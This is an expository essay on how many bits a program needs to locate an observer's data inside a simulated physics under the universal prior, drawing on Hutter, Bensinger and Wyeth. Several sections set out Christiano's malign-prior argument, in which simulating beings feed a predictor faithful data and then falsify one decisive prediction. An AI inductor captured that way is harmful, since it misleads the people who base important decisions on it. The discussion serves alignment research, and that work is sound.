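# The cost of locating an observer's data in the true physics under the universal prior

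## How the universal prior turns description length into probability

The universal prior assigns probabilities to sequences of data before any of the data have been observed. Roughly, the shorter the computer programs that can produce a sequence, the more probable the sequence is. Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. Theorists of induction, which means inferring what comes next from what came before, use it as an ideal standard for prediction. Since 2016, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued over a strange consequence of it. A program that reproduces one observer's data by simulating the physical world must also contain instructions for locating that observer, and these may be much longer than the code for the laws of physics.

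A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for every hypothesis and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. The rules for revising them don't determine the starting probabilities, which are called the prior. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) reports the standard view that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify in any absolute sense, so no prior deserves the name "universal". Solomonoff tried to construct a universal prior by giving some weight to every pattern a computer could generate. Sterkenburg doubts that the attempt succeeds, partly because no computer can calculate the result. An exact calculation would require knowing whether each program still running will ever print another bit. Arguments about the universal prior therefore concern what an ideal predictor would conclude.

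### Programs and their weights

The definition of the universal prior starts from a universal machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input includes that machine's description. Here, a program is a finite string of bits on the input tape. The machine reads it from left to right and writes bits to an output tape, and it can never erase a bit it has written.

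That output represents a data stream, the sequence of bits that an inductor receives, for example from one camera. An inductor is a system that predicts the next bit from the bits so far.

The description length K(x) of a sequence x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A million zeros have a very small description length, because the program needs only a loop and the number one million. A million coin flips almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits, because no program is much shorter than one that lists the flips. If the machine already has other information y, K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x from y. A photographic negative has a long description on its own but a very short one given the photograph.

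Solomonoff's prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n. This is the chance that someone who flipped a fair coin for each bit of input would happen to write exactly that program. The prior probability of a data stream is the sum of the weights of all the programs whose output begins with it. (A program counts only if no initial part of it already does the job, which prevents double counting.)

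Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest program usually contributes much of the sum, and most of the debate compares only the shortest programs. This comparison is approximate, and Sterkenburg notes that the sum can differ from the shortest program's weight by more than a constant factor. Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, notes that a hypothesis can be more probable than its shortest program suggests if it has many equivalent programs, as might happen if any of a large number of coordinate systems would serve equally well.

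An inductor predicts by conditioning the prior on the data so far. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the alignment researcher Mark Xu (2020) gives the example of an inductor that has seen 0101 and has to predict the next bit. It takes the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011 and rescales them so that they add up to one. With invented numbers, suppose the programs for 01010 have a total weight of 2^-8 and those for 01011 a total weight of 2^-13. The ratio is 32 to 1, so the inductor predicts a 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97 percent.

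The same calculation can be described as a process of elimination. When a new bit arrives, every program that printed the opposite bit is eliminated, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Some hypotheses assign probabilities to the next bit instead of printing it, and their weights are multiplied by the probability they gave the bit that arrived. So as long as two programs print the same observed data, the odds between them stay at their starting value, which depends only on the programs' lengths, however much data arrives.

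### What a difference in bits is worth

If two programs fit the data equally well and one is n bits longer, the shorter one is 2^n times as probable. With a difference of ten bits, the factor is 1,024, which leaves the longer program about 0.1% of their combined probability. With thirty bits, the factor is about 1.07 billion. With a hundred bits, roughly a dozen typed characters, it is about 1.27 × 10^30.

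Probabilities can also be converted into bits. A hypothesis that depends on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance in a simulated world takes a penalty of about ten bits. Enough longer programs can together match a shorter one, so 1,024 separate programs, each ten bits longer than a rival, have the same total weight as the rival.

Description length also limits the inductor's total loss. Loss is logarithmic, so an inductor loses one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to the bit that came, and ten bits if it gave 1/1,024. Sterkenburg shows that when a predictor mixes many hypotheses, its total loss on any data stream exceeds that of any one of them by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight, which is n bits for a weight of 2^-n. If a 1,000-bit program prints the true data stream without error, the inductor will therefore lose at most 1,000 bits in total.

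That is a strong guarantee for routine forecasting, but it limits only the total loss, not when the loss occurs. Suppose that a false program has matched all the data so far and is 30 bits shorter than the true one. At the next bit on which the two disagree, the inductor favors the false program's prediction at odds of about a billion to one. Its loss on that prediction is about 30 bits, well within the 1,000-bit limit, but the guarantee does little to protect someone whose important decision depends on that prediction.

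All of these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine shifts them by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines. But Sterkenburg points out that, for a given sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the gap as large as one likes. This is a serious problem when the differences being compared are tens of bits.

### Why a whole universe can be simpler than a room

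The weight of a program depends on its length alone. Running time costs nothing, and neither does memory. A program that repeats some step 10^100 times can be shorter than one that repeats it 73,059,182,644 times, because 10^100 takes fewer symbols to write down, and in that case it gets the greater weight even though no physical computer could finish the job. (A variant, the speed prior, does charge for time, but only by the logarithm: doubling the running time costs about one bit.)

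This leads to a notion of simplicity that Xu calls "unintuitive". His illustration is an inductor that has to predict what a certain person will type next. He lists four kinds of program that could do it:

- simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, and read off what gets typed;
- simulate the whole Earth, and read off what that person types;
- simulate the entire universe from the beginning of time, and read off what that person types;
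- simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have reason to simulate this one, and output what the person types in their simulation.

The universal prior may well favor a program that simulates the whole universe over one that simulates only a person's surroundings, even though a software developer would choose the second to avoid wasting computation. A program that simulates one room must specify the room's initial state, including the wiring of the brain that is about to do the typing, and no short rule generates that enormous amount of detail. A program that simulates the universe can begin from a much simpler state. The room and the brain then arise during the run without adding to the program's length, as long as chance plays no part in producing them.

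The universe program can describe its starting state more briefly than the room program, but the instructions it needs for finding the keyboard offset part of this advantage. The keyboard is easy to find in a simulated room, whereas in a simulated universe it is one object among everything that has ever existed. Xu thinks simulating the universe and picking out the typing could be the shortest option overall, but he expects the picking out to be "a very complicated procedure" that makes the total length quite high.

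Xu uses an analogy to explain why a program might be shorter if it runs through another universe. He imagines a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every character of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write nearly any program in this language is therefore to type exec once, with each character repeated ten times, and put an ordinary Python program inside the quotation marks. Similarly, going through another universe could make a program shorter if that universe has a short description and our typist is easy to find in its inhabitants' simulation.

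### The camera and the claim

Xu credits the argument to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who set it out in 2016 with a camera in place of the typist. In Christiano's example, people in 2020 build a camera for an AI system, collect a sequence of bits from it, condition the universal prior on that sequence, and use the resulting predictions to make decisions with real economic stakes. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a more specific use of the same setup. People feed an inductor bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which will come from a person who is going to sit in a sealed room and think for a year. A good prediction would give them the results of that year's thinking in advance.

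What would the right answer look like, as a program? It would simulate the true physics and read out the camera's bits. That program is the honest hypothesis, and it has two parts. One part holds the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe. The other is the bridge rule, which turns the simulated world into the observer's data by specifying where the bits are found and how to read them. The length of the honest hypothesis is therefore roughly

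K(physics) + K(bridge rule | physics),

where "physics" covers the starting state as well as the laws.

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2010) had already written down a sum of this form, also with a video camera as the stand-in for an observer. He pairs a program that generates a universe with a second program that extracts the observations from it, and proposes choosing the pair with the smallest total length. He counts the second program because without it the best theory of everything would be worthless. A very short program can print all the whole numbers in binary, one after another. Its output contains every finite string of bits, including a complete record of any finite universe that can be written down in bits. The program predicts nothing until someone specifies where in the output to look, and that specification is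 as long as the record itself.

Christiano claims that the second term is also large in the camera example, quite possibly larger than the first, because the camera's bits are not a natural quantity in fundamental physics and the camera occupies one particular spot among a great many in the universe. He expected the honest hypothesis to be much shorter than anything existing compression software could achieve on the same footage, but long enough that a shorter program could exist.

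The shorter program he had in mind is the simulator hypothesis. This program simulates another universe with very simple laws. Given enough time, intelligent beings evolve there and come to control much of their world. They realise that programs like the one generating their universe carry weight in the universal prior, and that people in other universes may use the prior to make important decisions. So they work out what such a decision-maker's camera would record, and write those bits at a place in their own world from which a simple program might read its output. A program that simulates their universe and reads from that place now prints the camera's data. The beings' aims and scheme add nothing to the program's length, because both arise during the simulation. As long as the beings copy the camera faithfully, no footage is evidence against the hypothesis. If it is also shorter than the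 honest one, it dominates the inductor's predictions, and the beings can falsify a single prediction when it serves them best.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and the decision-maker's universe Predictoria. He reduces the dispute to whether the physics of Adversaria takes more bits to state than a pointer to the one planet in Predictoria where the predictor sits. If the pointer took no bits, the simulator hypothesis could win only by having simpler physics. If the pointer takes many bits and the simulators can avoid most of them, they may start with an advantage of tens or hundreds of bits. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

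## What a bridge rule has to specify

A simulation of the true physics contains everything the camera will ever record, but not in the form of camera bits. The simulated world's state might be a long list of field strengths at points in space, whereas the inductor's data are zeros and ones.

Rob Bensinger, who has written about this problem for AI alignment researchers, uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for a proposed link between a modeled world and a reasoner's data. A bridge hypothesis is a bridge rule that the reasoner holds with some probability and revises as data arrive, like a hypothesis about physics.

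### Tiles and colors

Bensinger's example is an imaginary predictor called Cai, which receives a sequence of colors and has to predict the next ones. The colors are cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y), and the sequence so far is CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY.

One hypothesis is that Cai's world is a closed three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or gray, and its next shade depends, by fixed rules, on the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai is the middle tile, so only four other tiles affect it directly.

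These rules alone cannot predict a color, because no tile is cyan, magenta or yellow. The hypothesis therefore needs a second part that translates tiles into colors. The colors come in groups of four, one for each of the tiles south, west, north and east of Cai, in that order. Cyan stands for black, yellow for white and magenta for gray. The first group, CYYM, therefore means a black tile to the south, white tiles to the west and north, and a gray tile to the east. To predict the fifth group, Cai applies the tile rules once more and translates the four neighboring tiles into colors.

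Even this small translation contains information. There are 24 orders for visiting the four neighbors and six ways to match three shades with three colors, which makes 144 possible translations. If their descriptions are all equally long, picking one takes about seven bits.

Bensinger then gives a rival hypothesis with simpler rules for the tiles and a more complicated translation. It accounts for the same sixteen colors but predicts something different next. The choice between the two depends on how a reasoner weighs complexity in the physics against complexity in the bridge rule, and Bensinger warns against penalizing complicated bridge rules too little or too much. With no penalty, the whole universe might consist of a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. If the penalty is too large, the reasoner will conclude that the world is made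 of objects shaped exactly like its own perceptions, since those need hardly any translation.

The universal prior charges for both parts at the same rate, because both are program text. Hutter applies this accounting to the old dispute in astronomy. The astronomical tables available in 1600 listed where the planets appear from Earth. A geocentric model describes those positions more or less directly, so the program that extracts the observations from it can be short. In a heliocentric model the motions are simpler, but the extracting program has to include a change of coordinates to recover the view from Earth. If both models had fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would have been the better theory only if

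Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G),

where q is the program for the motions, s is the extracting program, and G and H stand for geocentric and heliocentric. The saving on the motions has to exceed the cost of the coordinate change. (Any difference in accuracy counts separately, and it favored the heliocentric model once Kepler had refined it.)

### From the laws to the bits

The honest hypothesis for the camera's data has the same structure. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth quotes a breakdown by the cryptographer Wei Dai, which in words is

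K(laws) + K(initial conditions | laws) + K(pointer | the rest).

Each term counts only the information that the earlier terms don't provide. If the laws allowed just one starting state, the second term would be close to zero. A location with very long coordinates would add almost nothing if a short calculation could derive it from the physics. Wei Dai assumes a deterministic universe that never branches, so the sum has no term for chance events.

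His pointer locates the planet on which the predictor lives, but it doesn't specify which bits the inductor receives there. Wyeth remarks that, under the universal prior, the observations might come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud, so it takes further bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to a robot or a brain. On Christiano's account, generating the camera's data also requires understanding how the camera works, how it fits into the physical world around it and how it moves through space.

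A full bridge rule for the camera has to locate the camera and, inside it, the component whose state counts as the data. It also has to specify a start time. The stream begins when someone switches the camera on, billions of years into the simulation, and a program that starts reading too early will almost certainly print a wrong bit and be ruled out.

The region has to move with the camera. In coordinates fixed to the Sun, a camera on Earth travels about 30 kilometers every second, so a fixed region as wide as a five-millimeter sensor would contain the sensor for less than a millionth of a second. The simulated physics produces the camera's path, so the program doesn't have to list it. But the program needs a test for which matter still counts as the camera a moment later, and the test has to keep working when someone carries the camera into another room or replaces a part.

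A bridge rule also has to specify the sampling rate. If the program reads frames at a fixed interval, then for a recording of a million frames that interval has to be accurate to about one part in a million, or the reading will slip by a whole frame before the end. Specifying it that accurately takes about twenty bits. A real camera's clock also runs slightly faster or slower as its temperature changes, so no fixed interval would work for a long recording. The program could take its timing from the camera's clock signal, but then it would have to locate that signal too.

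Besides the pointer and its timing, a bridge rule needs a decoding rule, which specifies how the physical state at the chosen place becomes bits. If the data come from a camera, the length of the decoding rule depends on where in the camera the program takes its reading. Light passes through the lens, charge builds up on the sensor, circuits turn the charge into numbers, and software packs the numbers into a file. A program that reads the light must contain instructions for all the later conversions. A program that reads the memory chip at the end doesn't need those instructions, because the simulated electronics have already carried out the conversions.

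Bensinger imagines an AI that examines its own transistors under a microscope and discovers that each has either a positive or a negative voltage. The AI then needs only one more bit to specify whether positive means 1 or 0, because it has already found the transistors and knows what a voltage is. A program that starts from fundamental physics also has to define voltage in terms of fields or particles and specify how to find the right transistors.

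The extracting program can perform any computation on the simulation's data, and Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, warns against thinking that it merely copies out a stretch of the simulated world. It has to do more than copy, because a particle-by-particle description of the world includes much detail that the observer's data leave out. Splitting the total into physics and bridge rule assumes, as Leuenberger states, that the shortest program for the data computes the physical history along the way. Nobody can check this for a real camera by going through all the shorter programs. It seems plausible, because footage contains a great many bits and a few laws account for much of its structure, but there may be other ways to compress footage that nobody has thought of. A smaller worry is that the physics and the pointer might share code,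 for example if one string of bits served both as part of the laws and as a coordinate. Conditional description length already allows for this, because K(pointer | the rest) counts only what the pointer adds.

### A hard drive in the Game of Life

Two bridge rules for the same world can differ enormously in length. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that the true physics is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns of cells work as general-purpose computers, so a large enough grid could conceivably contain a civilization with hard drives.

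A first example is a program that simulates this world and prints the state of one cell after every step. If the grid began with a single live cell, that cell's position is an obvious choice. The simulation already stores the cell's state, so the read-out needs little more than one extra instruction in the main loop. Reading the cell only every thousandth step adds just a counter and the number 1,000.

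Suppose the program has to print a data set stored on a hard drive. A real drive stores bits as the magnetization of tiny patches of the disk, but the rules of the Game of Life don't include magnetism. A magnetic patch would be an arrangement of particle-like patterns, each made of many cells, and the whole drive would be moving across the grid at high speed.

| What the rule must settle | One cell, read at every step | Data set on a hard drive |
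|---|---|---|
| Region | The starting cell | The drive, and the patches that hold the data |
| Start time | The first step | Some moment after someone has written the data |
| Tracking | None, since cells never move | Following the drive across the grid |
| Sampling | Every step | The order in which to visit the patches |
| Decoding | Alive is 1, dead is 0 | From cells to particles, from particles to magnetization, from magnetization to bits |

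Each entry in the right-hand column requires additional code, and none of that code helps to run the world. The program has to search the grid for the drive, work out which cells belong to each patch at a given moment, and calculate the direction of the patch's magnetization from those cells. Actual drives also store extra bits for correcting errors and may scatter one file over several parts of the disk, so the read-out would need more code to undo both.

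Christiano also describes an intermediate case, in which the data are spread over an arbitrary set of cells. The program would need to specify which cells to read, but it could read each one directly. The hard drive is more difficult because its bits are higher-level patterns rather than states of cells, and what they stand for depends on the drive's design.

A critic of Christiano's argument proposed a read-out that would be shorter to specify because it is built into the table of rules that governs a Turing machine. In the example, the table has 80 entries, and each entry may write a 0 to the output, write a 1 or write nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, so selecting one takes about 127 bits. Christiano replied that none of them would print the data from a camera inside the simulated world. Each entry corresponds to a small step of the simulation, such as updating a cell that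 has three live neighbors. The machine takes that step all over the grid, so the output would mix bits from everywhere. Printing only the camera's bits would require adding many new states to the machine.

Christiano concedes that the Game of Life is nothing like our physics, and that it would be an unnatural physics to get from a prior based on Turing machines. He thinks a more realistic example would make the contrast stronger. That seems right for the camera, since fundamental physics as we know it doesn't contain anything as convenient as a two-state cell. But he doesn't count the bits for either read-out, so the example supports ranking them but doesn't show how large the gap between them is.

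### Consciousness and self-location

A program that predicts the camera's data needs a bridge rule even though the camera presumably has no feelings. Bensinger's examples of data include the amount of memory a computer is using, which has no more to do with feeling than the camera's footage does. A bridge rule is therefore different from a law of consciousness, which would specify which physical processes give rise to which feelings. The two are easy to confuse because much of the writing on bridge rules is about observers and their experience.

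Both ideas apply when the data stream is someone's mental life. Leuenberger points out that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. He therefore treats the state of the whole brain, which he calls a mind-state, as the thing to extract, instead of the stream from the senses. Anyone who writes the extracting program then has to decide how to encode a mind, which involves questions that don't arise for a camera.

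Leuenberger's version shows how much a bridge rule can shorten a description. He puts the brain's memory capacity at at least a petabyte (about 8 × 10^15 bits) and expects a mind-state assembled at random to need a description of roughly that size. The mind-state of a person who lived has a description many orders of magnitude shorter, because a program can simulate the physics and extract the mind-state from the simulation. The bridge rule may be longer than the laws of physics and still be far shorter than the data it recovers.

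A belief about who one is can also look like a bridge rule. If Bob sees red and Sally sees blue in the same world, a person there with a complete description of that world still can't predict which color they are about to see unless they also know whether they are Bob or Sally. The universal prior gives weight to programs that read out Bob's data and to programs that read out Sally's, so the relative weights of the bridge rules can serve as probabilities of being Bob or Sally.

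The bridge rule still adds to the program's length when nobody is in doubt. The engineer who installed the camera knows which camera it is, but a program that simulates the universe from its beginning has to pick that camera out, because it doesn't have the engineer's knowledge as an input. Hutter makes the related point that locating the observer doesn't depend on the anthropic principle, the idea that we observe a universe like ours because we couldn't exist in a very different one. He adds that it has nothing to do with measurement in quantum mechanics.

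### Whether the physics already implies the bridge

There is a dispute about whether bridging laws, which connect brains with experience, lengthen a program. One view is that they needn't, because if consciousness plays a causal role in the physical world, a full description of that world may already imply what each brain experiences. A program's implications add nothing to its length, just as the theorems of arithmetic add nothing to the length of its axioms. A defender of this view argues that induction would then favor the same bridging laws for everyone, because the laws would follow from the physics.

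On the opposing view, an inductor given a record of one person's experience will arrive at a model of the external world and laws for how that person experiences it. The person may extend those laws to other people's brains, but the induction doesn't require it. The inductor would look for patterns in the experience even if no law connected that experience to the physical world.

The defender of implicit laws remarks that, in a sense, induction would find the same program even in a universe where consciousness is an illusion. If so, the disagreement is about what follows from the program and does not affect the program's length.

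A program still needs a read-out, because it has to print the data, not just imply them. If a universe contains two cameras whose recordings differ, its physics implies both recordings. But a program that contains only the physics has a single output, which can't begin with both recordings. At least one of them needs further instructions, and the more possible sources a world contains, the longer these instructions have to be on average. The same argument applies to minds. Even if the physics settles what everyone feels, a program whose output must match one person's experience still has to select that person.

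Bridging laws are nonetheless implicit in the physics for everything that happens inside the simulated world. The conversion of light into charge, and of charge into voltages on a memory chip, follows from the physics and adds no length to the program. But the program needs additional code to get from the simulated chip to the output tape, because the tape is outside the simulated world and the laws of that world don't describe this step. For the camera, the code must specify how to find and follow the chip, when to read it, how to define voltage in terms of the simulated fields, and, with one bit, whether a high voltage means 1 or 0.

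## Why a large universe makes a location expensive

Suppose a simulated world contains eight cameras and a program has to print the recording of one of them. A three-bit pointer is enough to pick one, because three bits have eight possible values. With a million cameras, the pointer needs about twenty bits. Picking one of N places takes about log2 N bits, so each doubling of N adds one bit. A program can use shorter pointers for a few places only if it uses longer ones for others.

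### The counting bound

A pointer sits inside a longer program, with no gap or punctuation mark after it, so the machine has to recognize where it ends. This means that no pointer can be the beginning of another. If 01 and 011 were both pointers, a machine that had just read 01 couldn't tell whether to stop. Coding theorists call a set of codewords without such overlaps a prefix code. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain, the lengths l1, l2, …, lN of the codewords in a prefix code always satisfy the Kraft inequality:

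2^-l1 + 2^-l2 + … + 2^-lN ≤ 1

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) contains a short proof, which can be explained with coin flips. The probability that an endless series of fair flips begins with a particular codeword of l bits is 2^-l. The series can't begin with two different codewords, because one would then be the beginning of the other, which is impossible in a prefix-free code. The N possibilities are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

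Under the inequality, the pointers share a fixed total of 1. Eight three-bit pointers use 1/8 each, which is all of it. If a programmer gives a favorite camera a one-bit pointer, that pointer uses half the total. The eight lengths could then be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7, which also use the whole total. Two cameras now have shorter pointers than before and five have longer ones, and the average length has risen from 3 bits to 4.375.

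No other choice of lengths brings the average below 3. The terms 2^-l add up to at most 1, so their ordinary average is at most 1/N. The geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary average, and the geometric mean of these terms is 2^-L, where L is the average pointer length. So 2^-L is at most 1/N, and L is at least log2 N. Grünwald and Vitányi present Claude Shannon's more general noiseless coding theorem, which also shows that the best prefix code comes within one bit of this limit.

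The Kraft inequality also limits how many places can have pointers much shorter than log2 N bits. A pointer that is c bits shorter contributes 2^c/N to a sum that cannot exceed 1, so at most one in 2^c of the N places can have a pointer that short. At most one place in 1,024 can have a pointer ten bits shorter, and at most about one in a million can have one twenty bits shorter.

The argument assumes only that the physics and the decoding rule are fixed and that different places need different pointers. It therefore holds even for the shortest possible pointers, however they specify a place. But it applies to all N places together and doesn't determine the length of the shortest pointer to any particular place.

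### Places with short pointers

The length of a place's pointer depends on what the rest of the program already contains. This is why the first live cell has such a short pointer in the Game of Life example. If the program numbers its cells, cell 0 also has a short pointer, as does any cell whose number has a short description, such as one billion.

Places with short pointers become rarer as the world grows. At most 2^40 places (about 1.1 trillion) can have pointers of 40 bits or fewer, however large the world is. In a world with 10^24 places, at most about one place in 900 billion has a pointer that short.

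A camera on Earth isn't obviously one of them. Cosmologists model the universe as almost uniform on the largest scales, with no center for Earth to be near. *Cosmological Parameters* (Cortês, Lahav and Liddle, 2026) summarizes the standard account, in which galaxies grew by gravity from slight variations in density that began as quantum fluctuations in the very early universe. The position of the Milky Way depends on the details of those variations, so its coordinates in any simply defined system probably have no pattern in their digits.

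Putting the origin of the coordinates at the camera leaves the combined length of the pointer and the physics code about the same. The pointer shrinks to (0, 0, 0), but the physics code then has to arrange the whole world around the camera. If a short rule generates the initial state from some other starting point, the code has to include the displacement from that point to the camera, which takes about as many bits as the shorter pointer saves.

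The camera may still have a short pointer that nobody has thought of. For example, a program might search for an object that fits a description instead of using coordinates.

### Coordinates in the observable universe

Coordinates let us put a definite figure on the length of a location's description. The figures below are for the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us, and assume that every place gets a coordinate of the same length. They measure the length of a location written out in full, and the shortest pointer to the same location may be much shorter.

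ESA's *How many stars are there in the Universe* multiplies 10^11 to 10^12 stars in our galaxy by a similar number of galaxies to get 10^22 to 10^24 stars. An index into a list of that many stars takes 73 to 80 bits. The factor of 100 uncertainty in the number of stars changes the index length by less than seven bits. This length excludes the code that recognizes stars in the simulation and puts them in order.

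The number of bits needed to specify a point in space depends on the volume that contains it. *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani, 2019) gives the radius of the observable universe as 46.3 billion light-years. (This is larger than the distance light covers in 13.8 billion years because space has expanded.) A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 3.5 × 10^80 cubic meters, or 3.5 × 10^89 cubic millimeters. Specifying one cubic millimeter, small enough to lie inside a component of a camera, takes about 298 bits.

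The program also needs a start time. Cortês and colleagues give the age of the universe as 13.797 billion years, or about 4.4 × 10^20 milliseconds, so picking out one millisecond takes about 69 bits. The place and the time together take 366 bits.

A program could also use a much finer grid, based on the Planck length and the Planck time. These are natural units formed by combining the speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant. The Planck length is 1.616 × 10^-35 meters (Groom and Scott, 2024, *Astrophysical Constants and Parameters*), and the Planck time is 5.39 × 10^-44 seconds (*What is the Planck time?*). Nobody knows whether space and time consist of cells of this size, but if they did, the coordinates of one cell would take just under 817 bits.

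| What the coordinates pick out | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 10^22 to 10^24 | 73.1 to 79.7 |
| One cubic millimeter of space | 3.5 × 10^89 | 297.5 |
| One millisecond of history | 4.4 × 10^20 | 68.6 |
| One cubic Planck length of space | 8.3 × 10^184 | 614.3 |
| One Planck time of history | 8.1 × 10^60 | 202.3 |
| One Planck-scale cell of space and time | 6.7 × 10^245 | 816.6 |

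The last row multiplies today's volume by the age of the universe, as if the region had always been its present size. Allowing for expansion would reduce the number of cells by a factor of three or four, so specifying one would take about two fewer bits.

A starting point that is off by a tenth of a millimeter may still lie inside the right component of the camera, and the program's tracking code has to work out the component's boundaries anyway, so locating the camera requires far less than Planck-scale precision. Planck-scale coordinates take 450 more bits than the coarser ones, and nearly all of those bits specify detail that makes no difference to the recording.

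### How a short law makes a large world

The observable universe may be a tiny part of the whole. Totani estimates the size of the whole from cosmic inflation, a burst of exponential expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the very early universe. Inflation can explain why the observable universe is so uniform only if it stretched all lengths by a factor of at least e^60, or about 10^26. Totani thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if inflation had stopped right at that minimum, because the uniform region it produced would now be about as large as the observable universe. If inflation lasted twice as long as the minimum, the region contains about 10^100 stars, and an index for one of them takes 332 bits. If it lasted three times as long, the region contains about 10^178 stars, and the index takes 591 bits.

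The description of the physics hardly grows with the size of the universe. *Eternal inflation and its implications* points out that an exponential is by far the easiest way to get a huge number from modest ones. The visible universe contains about 10^90 particles, and with inflation a theory needs to explain only 60 or 70 expansions by a factor of e to account for them.

The same is true of program length. If the honest hypothesis stores the duration of inflation as a whole number, changing it from 60 to 180 takes two more binary digits, because 60 has six and 180 has eight. The same change adds more than 500 bits to the index of a star. Under the universal prior, a slightly longer program can therefore describe a world so much larger that specifying a typical place in it takes many more bits.

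### Hutter's complete theories

Hutter finds this trade-off throughout the history of astronomy. As people's models of the world improved, the modeled world became larger and the observer's place in it less special. A young child, he writes, believes that it is the center of the world, so its position is always (0, 0, 0). Later it learns that it is one of billions of people. The new view is better in most ways, but it raises a new question of why the child is this particular person.

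The geocentric model still had humanity as a whole at the center. The heliocentric model has the Sun at the center and Earth as the third of eight planets, and doesn't explain why we live on that one. In modern cosmology, the Sun is one of billions of stars in our galaxy, and our galaxy is one of billions.

Hutter calculates each of these losses in bits. To find the Sun, he sorts all the stars that have ever existed by formation date, which a simulation of the universe would provide. He assumes 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each, and multiplies by three because the Sun belongs to roughly the third generation of stars. The Sun's index in this list takes about 75 bits. He calls the factor of three very crude, but it adds less than two bits. Picking Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits.

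Lists like these take fewer bits than a grid that covers all of space, because most of space is empty. The smallest cube that contains Earth holds about 2 × 10^30 cubic millimeters, so a position inside it takes 101 bits. Adding the 78 bits for Earth makes 179, compared with 298 for a cubic millimeter anywhere in the observable universe. But a program that works with fields or particles also needs definitions of a star and a planet, and neither Hutter's figures nor the 179 bits include those definitions.

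Hutter describes the number of bits needed to locate an observer as tiny. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Even the shortest version would then take 16,000 bits, more than a hundred times the number needed to locate one person. Hutter wants to explain why science was right to adopt theories in which we live at an unremarkable place, and for that purpose 111 bits are negligible because the larger theories predict so much more. But when two programs have made the same predictions so far, as the honest hypothesis and the simulator hypothesis have, a difference of 111 bits amounts to odds of about 2.6 × 10^33 to one.

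Hutter calls a theory of everything complete only if it includes the observer. A complete theory has to specify the initial conditions, the way the world changes over time, the observer's location, any random noise and what the observer is able to perceive. In the formal version, his two programs, q for the world and s for the observer, run on a universal machine U:

U(q) = u

U(s, u) = o

The machine first runs q, which produces u, a string of bits that encodes the whole history of the world. Hutter compares u to the file of a high-resolution three-dimensional film that runs from the Big Bang to the end of the universe. The machine then runs s, which can read any part of u and produces the observations o. For a camera, s is the bridge rule, which specifies the camera's location, its orientation and what it can detect.

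The pair (q, s) counts as perfect if o agrees with every bit the real observer has received so far. Among the perfect pairs, Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s) and takes the rest of its output as the forecast. He calls the result subjective because two observers in the same world can share q but need different versions of s. If a theory gets some of the bits wrong, he adds the length of a table of corrections. (Theories that involve chance need another term, for the random outcomes.)

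The rule penalizes a world's size only through the extra length it adds to s. As with the heliocentric model, the larger world must shorten the rest of the description by more than it lengthens s. By Hutter's estimates, the step from Earth to the observable universe easily meets this condition.

### A universe that contains every recording

A theory of many universes can predict little about what we will observe until someone specifies which universe is ours. Hutter discusses one such theory, the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that every black hole gives rise to a new universe with different properties. If there are enough of these universes, the proposal explains why one like ours exists, but it doesn't specify which one is ours.

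A more extreme theory holds that every universe a computer could generate exists. A fairly short program can produce them all by running every possible program a few steps at a time in rotation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a multiverse, which includes our universe if ours is computable. To extract our observations, s has to specify which program generates our universe, and that specification is an ordinary theory of physics. The total length exceeds the ordinary theory's by a fixed number of bits, which are needed to run all the programs and pick one. The theory is therefore almost as good as any other, but only because s now specifies the laws of physics instead of q.

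Hutter's limiting case is the short program mentioned earlier that prints all the whole numbers in binary, one after another. Its output, 11011100101…, is a binary version of Champernowne's number, and Hutter calls it the "All-a-Carte" universe. Since it contains every finite recording, almost all the bits needed to describe a particular recording specify its location.

If a recording of n bits begins with a 1, its place in the list is the recording itself read as a binary number. For example, the recording 1011 is the number eleven in binary, and it is the eleventh entry. Writing down where to look therefore takes the same n bits as writing down the recording.

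A recording may also appear earlier, across the boundaries between entries. For example, 1011 starts at the second digit of the string, where 10 is followed by 11. But the counting bound shows that these early appearances can't shorten pointers much on average. There are 2^n recordings of n bits and each needs a different pointer, so the average pointer has at least n bits.

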